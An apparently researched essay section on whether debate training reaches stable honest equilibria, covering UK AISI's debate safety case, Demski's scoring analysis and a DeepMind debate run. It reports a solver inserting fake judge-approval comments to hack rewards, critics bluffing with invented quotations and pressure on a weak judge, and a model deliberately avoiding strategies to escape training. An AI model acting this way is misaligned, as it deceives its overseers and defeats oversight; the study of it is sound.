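Guan and Hou's run never came close enough to an honest equilibrium to test whether it attracts. A developer who wanted to use a debate-trained system would have to argue that training had reached such an equilibrium and would stay there. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched an argument of this kind as a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their system is a slightly superhuman agent that does research for an AI company inside a sealed datacentre, for perhaps 12 hours at a time. They count the agent as honest if its answers are correct. Many of the details are hypothetical and depend on future research.

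### Three claims about training

The part of the argument that concerns training aims to show that the debaters have reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither could do much better by switching to any other policy. Buhl and colleagues break this down into three subclaims:

1. An efficient pair of models exists that achieves the equilibrium.
2. Training has reached a local equilibrium.
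3. That local equilibrium is approximately a global one.

The safety case would rely on a proof that an efficient honest equilibrium exists, where "efficient" means that the estimator needs at most polynomially more compute than the prover. When the safety case was written, prover–estimator debate was still unpublished, and it was unclear whether polynomial-time algorithms could construct the debaters. A theorem published since then bounds the estimator's size, but the bound grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split.

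For local convergence, they offer two kinds of evidence: the returns from further training are diminishing, and the outputs look at least roughly reasonable.

The safety case has the most gaps in the step from a local to a global equilibrium. Linear-time algorithms can solve tabular leader–follower games, where a table lists every possible choice. The safety case uses this as weak evidence that training could find the global equilibrium in a reasonable time. But a language model's debates are far too large for a table, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens. The safety case also includes the caveat that debate may be especially slow to solve. A model may rely on heuristics learned from many examples, and turning those into deductive steps could take a huge tree of subclaims.

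Buhl and colleagues have no good evidence that gradient descent won't get stuck at a poor local optimum. They guess that the main danger is a model that deliberately avoids trying some strategies so that training can't reinforce them, and they don't yet know how to rule this out. In the forum version of their safety case sketch, they say they "aren't confident that the holes can be patched".

### What a finished run looks like

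Steady rewards and reasonable-looking transcripts are weaker evidence of local convergence than they seem, because a run can produce both without being at an equilibrium. Rewards also level off at the kind of stable point described earlier, where the critic has stopped raising a winning objection. The transcripts look reasonable there too, partly because the critic no longer points out their flaws.

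A cycle could also pass a test that looks for a plateau in reward. In the checking game at c = 0.1, the players settle into a cycle in which the debater's lying rate swings between zero and 11 per cent. The debater's expected reward stays between about 0.042 and 0.054, because near the equilibrium the reward changes with the product of the two players' distances from equilibrium, and both distances are small. If 5 per cent of answers are lies, the average reward over 1,000 debates has a typical error of about 0.007, so a developer could easily mistake the variation in reward for noise. With smaller training steps, one cycle would take thousands of updates and the reward curve would look even flatter.

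Diminishing returns may also never appear. A commenter on the forum version expected further reinforcement learning to always improve the debaters' ratings somewhat, in which case a developer would need another way to decide when the debaters are good enough. Ratings can also rise without any progress. For example, when two players circle the equilibrium of f = xy, each does better on average against its opponent's recent past versions than against the current one, no matter how long they circle.

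Buhl and colleagues list a more informative test, though they offer it in support of the third subclaim. This is the freezing check described earlier, in which the developer trains the estimator further against a frozen prover and sees whether the prover's reward falls. It would expose the critic that had stopped objecting.

Whether freezing one player and training the other exposes the loop in the checking game depends on when the developer does it. If the developer freezes the debater when it is lying most, the critic learns to check every claim and the debater's reward falls by about 0.07. If the developer freezes the debater just as its lying rate passes 4.8 per cent, the critic can gain nothing by training against it. The developer could then freeze the critic instead. If the critic is checking 42 per cent of claims at that point, a debater that trains against it will learn to lie every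 time and raise its reward from about 0.05 to 0.16.

A run that passes is harder to interpret. In the earlier example with ρ = 4 and three splits, the prover–estimator theorem requires training to come within about 0.00004 of equilibrium. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 per debate, it takes about 160 million debates to reduce the standard error to that size. The estimator might also fail to find an improvement that exists.

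Freezing the estimator raises another problem. The theorem is about Stackelberg equilibria in which the prover leads, and at such an equilibrium the prover may well be able to exploit a frozen estimator. A fairer test would retrain the estimator after each change to the prover and then compare the prover's rewards. Buhl and colleagues use a definition closer to Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game every global Nash equilibrium is also a Stackelberg equilibrium, so the theorem would cover it, but the game between two particular networks may not have a global Nash equilibrium.

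None of these tests shows that training would stay at the equilibrium. In a game with shared interests, a saddle point of the training dynamics can pass tests that freeze either player, because training leaves it only when both players move. To test for this, the developer would also have to disturb both players and let them train together again.

### Training that continues during deployment

The sketch needs the equilibrium to hold long after the initial training. During deployment, the models continue to debate the agent's answers and actions, and the developer retrains them on the same reward every k steps. Buhl and colleagues rely on this retraining to keep the error rate below a limit ε, which is somewhat higher than the rate ε′ at the end of training. They argue that the models then face "the same optimisation pressure towards truthfulness as during training".

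This is a claim about stability. If the honest equilibrium is attracting, training updates will correct the small errors that new kinds of question introduce. If it is repelling, the same updates will move the models away from it. Freezing the models would prevent that drift but leave them with no protection against unfamiliar questions.

Buhl and colleagues call this part of the argument straightforward, and mainly ask for evidence that the developer has configured the updates correctly, which includes making them frequent enough. Suppose a developer retrains a tenth as often and takes steps ten times as large to keep pace. In the spiralling game from earlier, raising the step size from 0.05 to 0.5 would exceed the limit of 0.4 and make a stable equilibrium unstable.

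New questions can also move the equilibrium. If it moves at speed v and training pulls the models towards it at rate μ, the models lag behind it by roughly v/μ, so the gap is wider when the incentive for honesty is weak. The critic may also drift during a long honest period, as in the checking game at c = 0.

The sketch also gives a bound on the total loss compared with an aligned system. If no single decision can cost more than D, the loss over T decisions is of the order of

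Dk√T + Dε′T.

The first term comes from adapting, and its share of the total shrinks as T grows. The second comes from the errors that remain at equilibrium. If k = 10 and ε′ = 0.05, the second term exceeds the first after 40,000 decisions, ignoring constants.

Even with a bound on the total, the error rate can exceed ε at times. If ε were 8 per cent, the loop at c = 0.1 would average 4.8 per cent, which is within the limit, but would exceed the limit at its peak. This matters because the safety case also relies on the agent making too few bad decisions in a single run to sabotage its research. If the agent took 1,000 actions per run, it would make about 48 bad decisions on average, but about 110 in a run at the peak.

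### Dishonest equilibria can attract too

The stability test depends only on the rewards, and the truth affects the rewards only through the judge. Suppose two debaters each choose between a true and a false answer. When they disagree, the judge picks the false answer 60 per cent of the time, and when they agree, the judge tosses a coin. Giving the false answer raises a debater's chance of winning by 10 percentage points whatever the other does, so both debaters lying is a strict equilibrium, and gradient play reaches it from any starting point. If the judge instead picked the true answer 60 per cent of the time, both debaters being honest would be an equally strong attractor.

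A better judge would solve the problem in that example. Abram Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* considers a harder case, in which debaters can correct the judge's mistakes but can also fool the judge again. After each argument, the judge decides whether it convincingly rebuts the previous one. If it does, the debater who made it gains 1 point and the other loses 2. A debater who concedes gains nothing.

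The larger penalty is meant to make a beaten debater concede. Let s be the chance that a dishonest rebuttal goes unanswered, either because the debate ends or because the opponent misses the flaw. With a penalty of 1, the lie earns 1 − (1 − s) = s on average, so it is never worse than conceding. Honesty is then at best a weak equilibrium, and Demski noted in the discussion under the post that a strategy of lying only when the alternative is conceding could invade it. With a penalty of 2, the lie earns 2s − 1 on average, so conceding is strictly better if s is below one half.

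The same penalty can also leave a lie unchallenged. Suppose the first debater opens with a lie, and an honest rebuttal has probability r of meeting a convincing but dishonest counter-rebuttal. The honest rebuttal then earns 1 − 2r on average, so if r is above one half, the second debater does better by conceding, and the lie stands. Rohin, a commenter, raised this objection, and Demski accepted that it was a serious problem.

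Each pattern can sustain itself. If debaters expect opponents to answer lies, they stop lying and r stays low, which makes honest rebuttals worthwhile. If they expect opponents to concede, they keep lying and r stays high. When both patterns are strict equilibria, each attracts nearby strategies, and the outcome depends on where training starts.

Rohin also argued more generally that if every argument, honest or not, has a convincing rebuttal, no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium, because nothing in the game distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones. The argument extends to stability. If swapping honest and dishonest arguments leaves every reward and every slope unchanged, the game Jacobian has the same eigenvalues at both equilibria, and no choice of learning rates could stabilise the honest equilibrium while destabilising the dishonest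 one.

Demski agreed about the worst case but replied that honest rebuttals may be easier to find. Training could then favour the honest equilibrium even though the scoring rule doesn't, because debaters would find honest rebuttals more often and learn them sooner. Demski roughly estimated that this would require even the easiest lie to be more than twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest honest rebuttal. The reply is plausible for early training, but the advantage may not last. Demski also supposed that a sufficiently intelligent adversary could find a rebuttal to any claim, and training that continues throughout deployment gives the debaters more time to find the difficult ones.

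The prover–estimator theorem avoids this worst case by assuming that the judge decides the final claims correctly. Buhl and colleagues similarly need to assume that the judges' systematic errors are limited, and they expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

Another commenter on the forum version doubted that two superhuman debaters would settle on conveying subtle truths, and thought they might compete to manipulate the judge. One of the sketch's four writers replied that this was uncertain and that experiments with better models would help settle it. The writer added that recursive debate should favour honesty more than ordinary debate does, because a debater can lose over a single inconsistency and can't hide it among many claims. But the sketch concedes that prover–estimator debate doesn't punish inconsistency between subclaims. A prover could define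 a term differently in two subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last claim might not notice.

### Questions for game theory and learning theory

UK AISI acknowledges in its research agenda that it needs some reason to believe that converged training implies equilibrium. It notes that learning theory guarantees near-optimal results only when everything is convex, and hopes that theories closer to real neural networks will do better. In games, even convexity doesn't guarantee that ordinary gradient play converges, as the outward spiral in f = xy shows. The agenda's proposed experiments include the frozen-player test and an implementation of prover–estimator debate. Guan and Hou have since attempted the implementation.

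The institute's funding programme invites outside researchers to work on related questions. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks whether theory can detect that models are at a local minimum and predict whether training will recover from a disturbance or diverge. It also asks how to maintain an error rate of ε during deployment. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* asks how varied and stable the equilibria are when an AI chooses what to reveal, and how a debater's awareness of being trained might change the game. It also asks whether modelling the debaters' limits as something other than a shortage of computation would change the equilibria.

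Detecting that each debater is at a local minimum of its own loss would not show that the equilibrium is stable. Training started nearby could still move away from it, as in the games with shared interests.

The learning-theory page also lists a problem with no known prior work, which is to find a critical learning rate that guarantees convergence to an equilibrium where honesty is optimal. Standard stability theory partly answers this by showing that training returns to a known stable equilibrium after small disturbances if the learning rate is below the limit from the finite-step stability test. Staying below this limit does not ensure that training reaches the equilibrium from a distant start. The limit also applies equally to honest and dishonest equilibria, so guaranteeing honesty would need further assumptions about the judge or about where training begins.

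## Google DeepMind's debate training run

In August 2026, Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a language model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. They mainly studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit mistakes in whatever scores it. They also ran the training long enough to test whether the debaters had stopped learning, and that test is probably the most direct evidence so far on where gradient-based debate training converges.

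### The game and its results

Each debate has two turns. The solver answers a problem similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, and the critic writes a short critique. Both reason privately before writing. The judge then votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is correct, and the solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour. The critic gets the rest, so six votes out of eight give the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards sum to 1, apart from penalties for badly formatted or overlong text.

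One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both solver and critic under different prompts. For each problem, the training procedure picks one of the two turns at random, samples several versions of it and updates the model on those versions only. About half of each batch therefore trains the solver and half the critic. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stays fixed and can solve about 66 per cent of the problems itself. The debating model starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, so the judge is weaker than the debaters for most of the run.

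| Training | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Solver and judge, no critic | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Solver, critic and judge | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Solver rewarded for correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Adding the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers. The gain is a modest two percentage points, based on four debate runs and three runs without a critic. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9 per cent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the estimate treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

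The period after the peak matters more for stability. Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability by the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Without a critic, the correlation fell steadily. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an approving critic, and by 30 per cent of the way through training about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's reliability held steady for much longer and the solver didn't learn to insert such comments.

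### Matches between checkpoints

As in the circling game, the current solver and critic can keep changing while the win rate between them stays steady. The win rate can also stay steady because they have stalled far from good play. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Impasse*, trained a small model to play both sides of a negotiation game. Its rewards and the length of its games rose normally, but its win rate against a fixed outside opponent, Gemini 2.0, collapsed. Nearly every match between the model's two sides had begun to end the same way, which left no differences in reward to learn from. When Wang and colleagues changed the training signal to favour rare outcomes, the model's average score against three outside opponents was 32 per cent, compared with 21 for the best existing method. The stalled model therefore had plenty of room to improve.

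For the debate run with 100-word critiques, Kenton and colleagues played checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) against each other instead of relying on the current win rate. Solvers played critics from the same stage of training, from 5 per cent of training earlier and from 5 per cent later. The solver has been learning if later solvers win more often against the same critic, and the critic has been learning if the same solver wins less often against later critics.

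By this measure, the critic improved for roughly the first 25 per cent of training and the solver for about the first 40 per cent. After that, the win rates showed no consistent trend and no clear cycling. Accuracy on held-out problems levelled off at about the same time, which is an outside check on the solver, but there was no similar check on the critic.

The lack of a trend after 40 per cent is evidence against a large cycle. In the circling game f = xy, a player's average advantage over older opponents is greatest against one from a quarter of a turn ago. It falls to zero at half a turn and becomes an equal disadvantage at three quarters. Matches between opponents spaced 5 per cent of training apart would therefore best reveal a cycle that takes 20 per cent of training. Their average win rate would not reveal a cycle that takes 10 per cent, although the win rates in individual matches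 would still rise and fall.

The test could fail to detect a small cycle. In the checking game at c = 0.1, for example, the debater's win rate varies by less than one percentage point across all pairings of a debater and a critic from the loop.

The run is also a weak test of the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared, in which critics lose the ability to expose lies once lying stops. About a quarter of the solver's answers were still wrong at peak accuracy, so the critic always had real errors to train on.

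Given the long plateau, the resting place probably repels slowly, if it repels at all. Training noise constantly pushes the model slightly off course. Even a push a thousandth of the size that would show up in the results would become visible within the remaining 60 per cent of the run if it doubled every 6 per cent of training.

None of this shows that the point where training settles is a Nash equilibrium. Matches between checkpoints compare only strategies that training has visited, so their results would look just as steady at the false equilibrium of the quadratic game with a = 2, b = 2 and c = 1.

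A further experiment suggests why the critic stopped improving so early. Kenton and colleagues froze a solver and trained only the critic, using the true answers. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do so. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or its feedback too noisy. The critic in the main run may therefore have stopped improving because better criticism raised its reward only slightly, rather than because it had reached the limit of its ability.

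### What the steadiness depended on

Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate for debate to a quarter of its usual value. Smaller steps help to contain spirals and noise, but they also make neighbouring checkpoints more alike, so some of the steadiness in the matches may be due to the policies changing more slowly. A debate run at the usual learning rate, with the same matches, would help to separate these effects.

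The critic's word limit mattered at least as much. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long text. Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their team add, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the solver's accuracy collapsed in such runs. The main runs used limits of 50, 100 or 150 words. At 150, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, but the solver's accuracy stayed stable.

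A lower learning rate can help training stay at an equilibrium that the game already has, whereas a word limit changes the game so that the critic's highest-reward strategy is no longer worthwhile. Earlier theory shows that a penalty on a player's own text needn't destabilise an equilibrium, but it can't establish whether the equilibrium is a good one. Kenton and colleagues point out that the limit may also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error.

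The critic also had to keep learning. In preliminary runs with a frozen critic, the solver did no better than it did without a critic, and sometimes did worse. This resembles the GAN experiments in which a generator learned to beat a frozen discriminator without making better images.

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters on mathematics problems with a similar setup. The solver became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse during training. That experiment used a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which could solve most of its easier problems before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. DeepMind used stronger models and harder problems, and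 updated all of the model's parameters.

A critic that faces mostly correct answers has few real errors to report, so bluffing may have been its best strategy. This could explain part of the difference. However, DeepMind's own critic exploited the judge when it had no word limit, so the tight word limits may explain more of the difference than the harder problems do.

The solver can improve even while the critic is fooling the judge, because its incentive to be right depends on how much more often it wins with a correct answer than with a wrong one. Suppose the judge accepts 80 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones, a gap of 50 percentage points. If the critic's bluffs lower these figures to 55 and 5 per cent, the solver loses more debates but the gap stays the same. Too much judge hacking can still harm the solver. If the critic wins nearly always and the figures fall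 to 2 and 1 per cent, the gap is only 1 point, which noise in the verdicts can easily hide.

### Accurate solvers and misleading critics

Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would tell the truth at equilibrium. In DeepMind's run, only the solver came close to doing so. Late in training, the critic sometimes pointed out steps the solver had skipped, but at other times it quibbled over the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex.

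Two debates show how the critiques varied. In one, the solver computed a minimum at a value its variable could never take, and the critic identified the error. In the other, the solver correctly found that x was 64 or 1/4. The critic declared the answer wrong, alleging that the solver had treated one case inconsistently, but that case yields no solutions. The judge checked the algebra and rejected the objection.

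The critic began training much closer to honesty. Its usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and to raise only errors that changed the outcome. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so late in training. A second prompt, which told the critic to make the strongest possible case against the solver, led to the same behaviour. This is a fairly clear case of training moving a player away from honest play. Honest criticism isn't an equilibrium in this game, because a critic that confirms a correct answer gives up the votes it might have won by attacking it.

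Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their team mostly don't mind if the critic lies, provided that its attacks make the solver more accurate, because they keep only the solver's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the client's case regardless of guilt. But they call the critic's use of bold type, capital letters and demands on the judge one of the main drawbacks of the work.

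The critic behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by disabling its private reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, inventing quotations from the solver or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level of debates with the normal judge, but the solver also began using capital letters and making accusations in its replies.

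So training settled at a point where play is accurate in one role and misleading in the other. Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of the solver's honesty, because it covers only final answers. A solver can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning or give a wrong one in good faith.

### One network in two roles

Most of the theory so far assumes that each player has its own parameters, but DeepMind's solver and critic share all of theirs. A shared network can stop changing where the two roles' gradients cancel, even if both roles could still improve. The calculations here are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

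Let x be the solver's strategy and y the critic's. The solver's cost is

F(x, y) = (x − 1)²/2 − (y + 1)²/2,

and the critic's cost is −F. With separate parameters, the solver moves to x = 1 and the critic to y = −1, which is the only Nash equilibrium. Now suppose a single parameter θ sets both strategies. The solver's half of the batch contributes a slope of θ − 1 and the critic's half a slope of θ + 1. The sum is 2θ, so training settles at θ = 0 from any start and returns there after any disturbance.

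At θ = 0, either role could lower its cost by 0.5 if it could move alone. The win rate doesn't show this, because F is zero both at θ = 0 and at the true equilibrium. Matches between late checkpoints would also look steady, because θ is close to zero in all of them.

Sharing parameters can also make training stay at points that separate players would leave. In the earlier quadratic game, with cost (a/2)x² + bxy + (c/2)y², the coupling b cancels and the combined slope is (a − c)θ, so the origin attracts whenever a exceeds c. With a = 2, b = 1 and c = 1, two separate players would leave the origin, because one eigenvalue is −0.62. A shared parameter returns to the origin, even though the critic's response there is its worst.

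A single shared parameter can't cycle. With many shared parameters, the coupling cancels only partly, so some rotation can remain. Still, parameter sharing may be one reason Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling, and two separate networks playing the same game might behave differently.

In an extreme case, sharing removes the learning signal completely. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, analysed a common training method that reinforces responses scoring above their group's average. If the method scores the same response once for each side of a zero-sum game and puts both scores in the same group, every reward r comes with a reward of −r for the same text. The two cancel exactly, so the model learns nothing about strategy. DeepMind's solver and critic write different texts in answer to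 different prompts, so their rewards don't cancel exactly in this way.

Role prompts can reduce the milder conflict too. *SPIRAL* (2025), which trains a single model on both sides of zero-sum games, uses them so the model can learn a different strategy for each side. It also compares each reward with the average for the same role, so that an advantage built into one side of the game doesn't distort learning.

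Suppose the prompts let the model adjust each role slightly, so that x = θ + 0.1u and y = θ + 0.1w, where only the solver's turns train u and only the critic's turns train w. The false resting place then disappears, and training eventually reaches the equilibrium at x = 1 and y = −1. But from a start at zero, the gap to the equilibrium shrinks at a rate of 0.01 and takes about 70 units of time to halve, whereas without the prompts any displacement from θ = 0 halves in about a third of a unit. A model whose roles are still slowly separating could easily look as if it had settled.

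The prompts clearly worked to some extent in DeepMind's run, since the same network solved problems carefully in one role and attacked good solutions in the other. Kenton and colleagues still list interference between the roles as a possible drawback of sharing a network, and note that separate networks would double the memory needed. *IB-RL* (2026) describes such an alternative for dialogue agents, in which the two roles take part in the same conversations but each has its own policy and optimiser and learns only from its own words and rewards.

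### Tests that would settle more

A developer could apply the freezing check to a shared network by making two copies of a late checkpoint, freezing one as the critic and training the other as the solver, then swapping the roles. Nie and colleagues measure exploitability, the sum of the two possible gains, which is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. In the example with one shared parameter, exploitability is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A computer can find it exactly for small games, but for language models further training gives only a lower bound, because the training may miss the best reply.

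On problems with known answers, the developer could also tell why the solver's reward had risen against the frozen opponent. If accuracy had risen too, the solver could still improve at mathematics, but if accuracy had fallen, it had found a new way to fool the judge or exploit that particular critic.

Making copies also gives each role its own parameters, so a gain might come from removing interference between the roles. To check this, the developer could keep training both copies, one in each role. If the copies moved steadily apart and then settled away from where they started, sharing parameters had probably forced a compromise between the roles.

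Kenton and colleagues also ran something close to a test of whether training moves toward this resting point from elsewhere. They prompted the solver to give wrong but convincing answers. Its accuracy began much lower, but training brought it to about the same peak as with the normal prompt, and late in training its behaviour was indistinguishable from the normal solver's. This suggests that training leads to accurate solving from a fairly wide range of starting points.

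However, solvers trained without a critic also recovered before they began to exploit the judge, so the critic contributed little to this recovery. The disturbance was also only a prompt, which Kenton and colleagues call a relatively mild stress test. With the weaker judge, a critic prompted to mislead was still inventing errors late in training, and its reward did little to discourage this.

A stronger test would disturb the model after it had settled, as in the test proposed earlier for prover–estimator debate. The developer could briefly train a late checkpoint to give false answers as solver and to concede as critic, then resume the debate game alongside an undisturbed copy. If the gap between the two copies shrank, the point where the model had settled would be attracting in that direction. A constant gap would suggest a flat direction, and a growing gap would suggest an unstable one.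 Some of the disturbances should move both roles at once, to reveal saddle points that neither role would leave on its own.

The learning rate should stay constant, because any run appears to settle if its steps shrink towards zero. The eigenvalues of the game Jacobian would measure the pull towards the equilibrium directly, but this test needs only ordinary training and a count of how often the solver is right and the critic concedes.

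The developer could also remove the word limit at a late checkpoint. If the critic soon returned to long critiques and won almost every debate, this would show that the solver's accuracy had depended on the limit, even if training had kept that accuracy stable.
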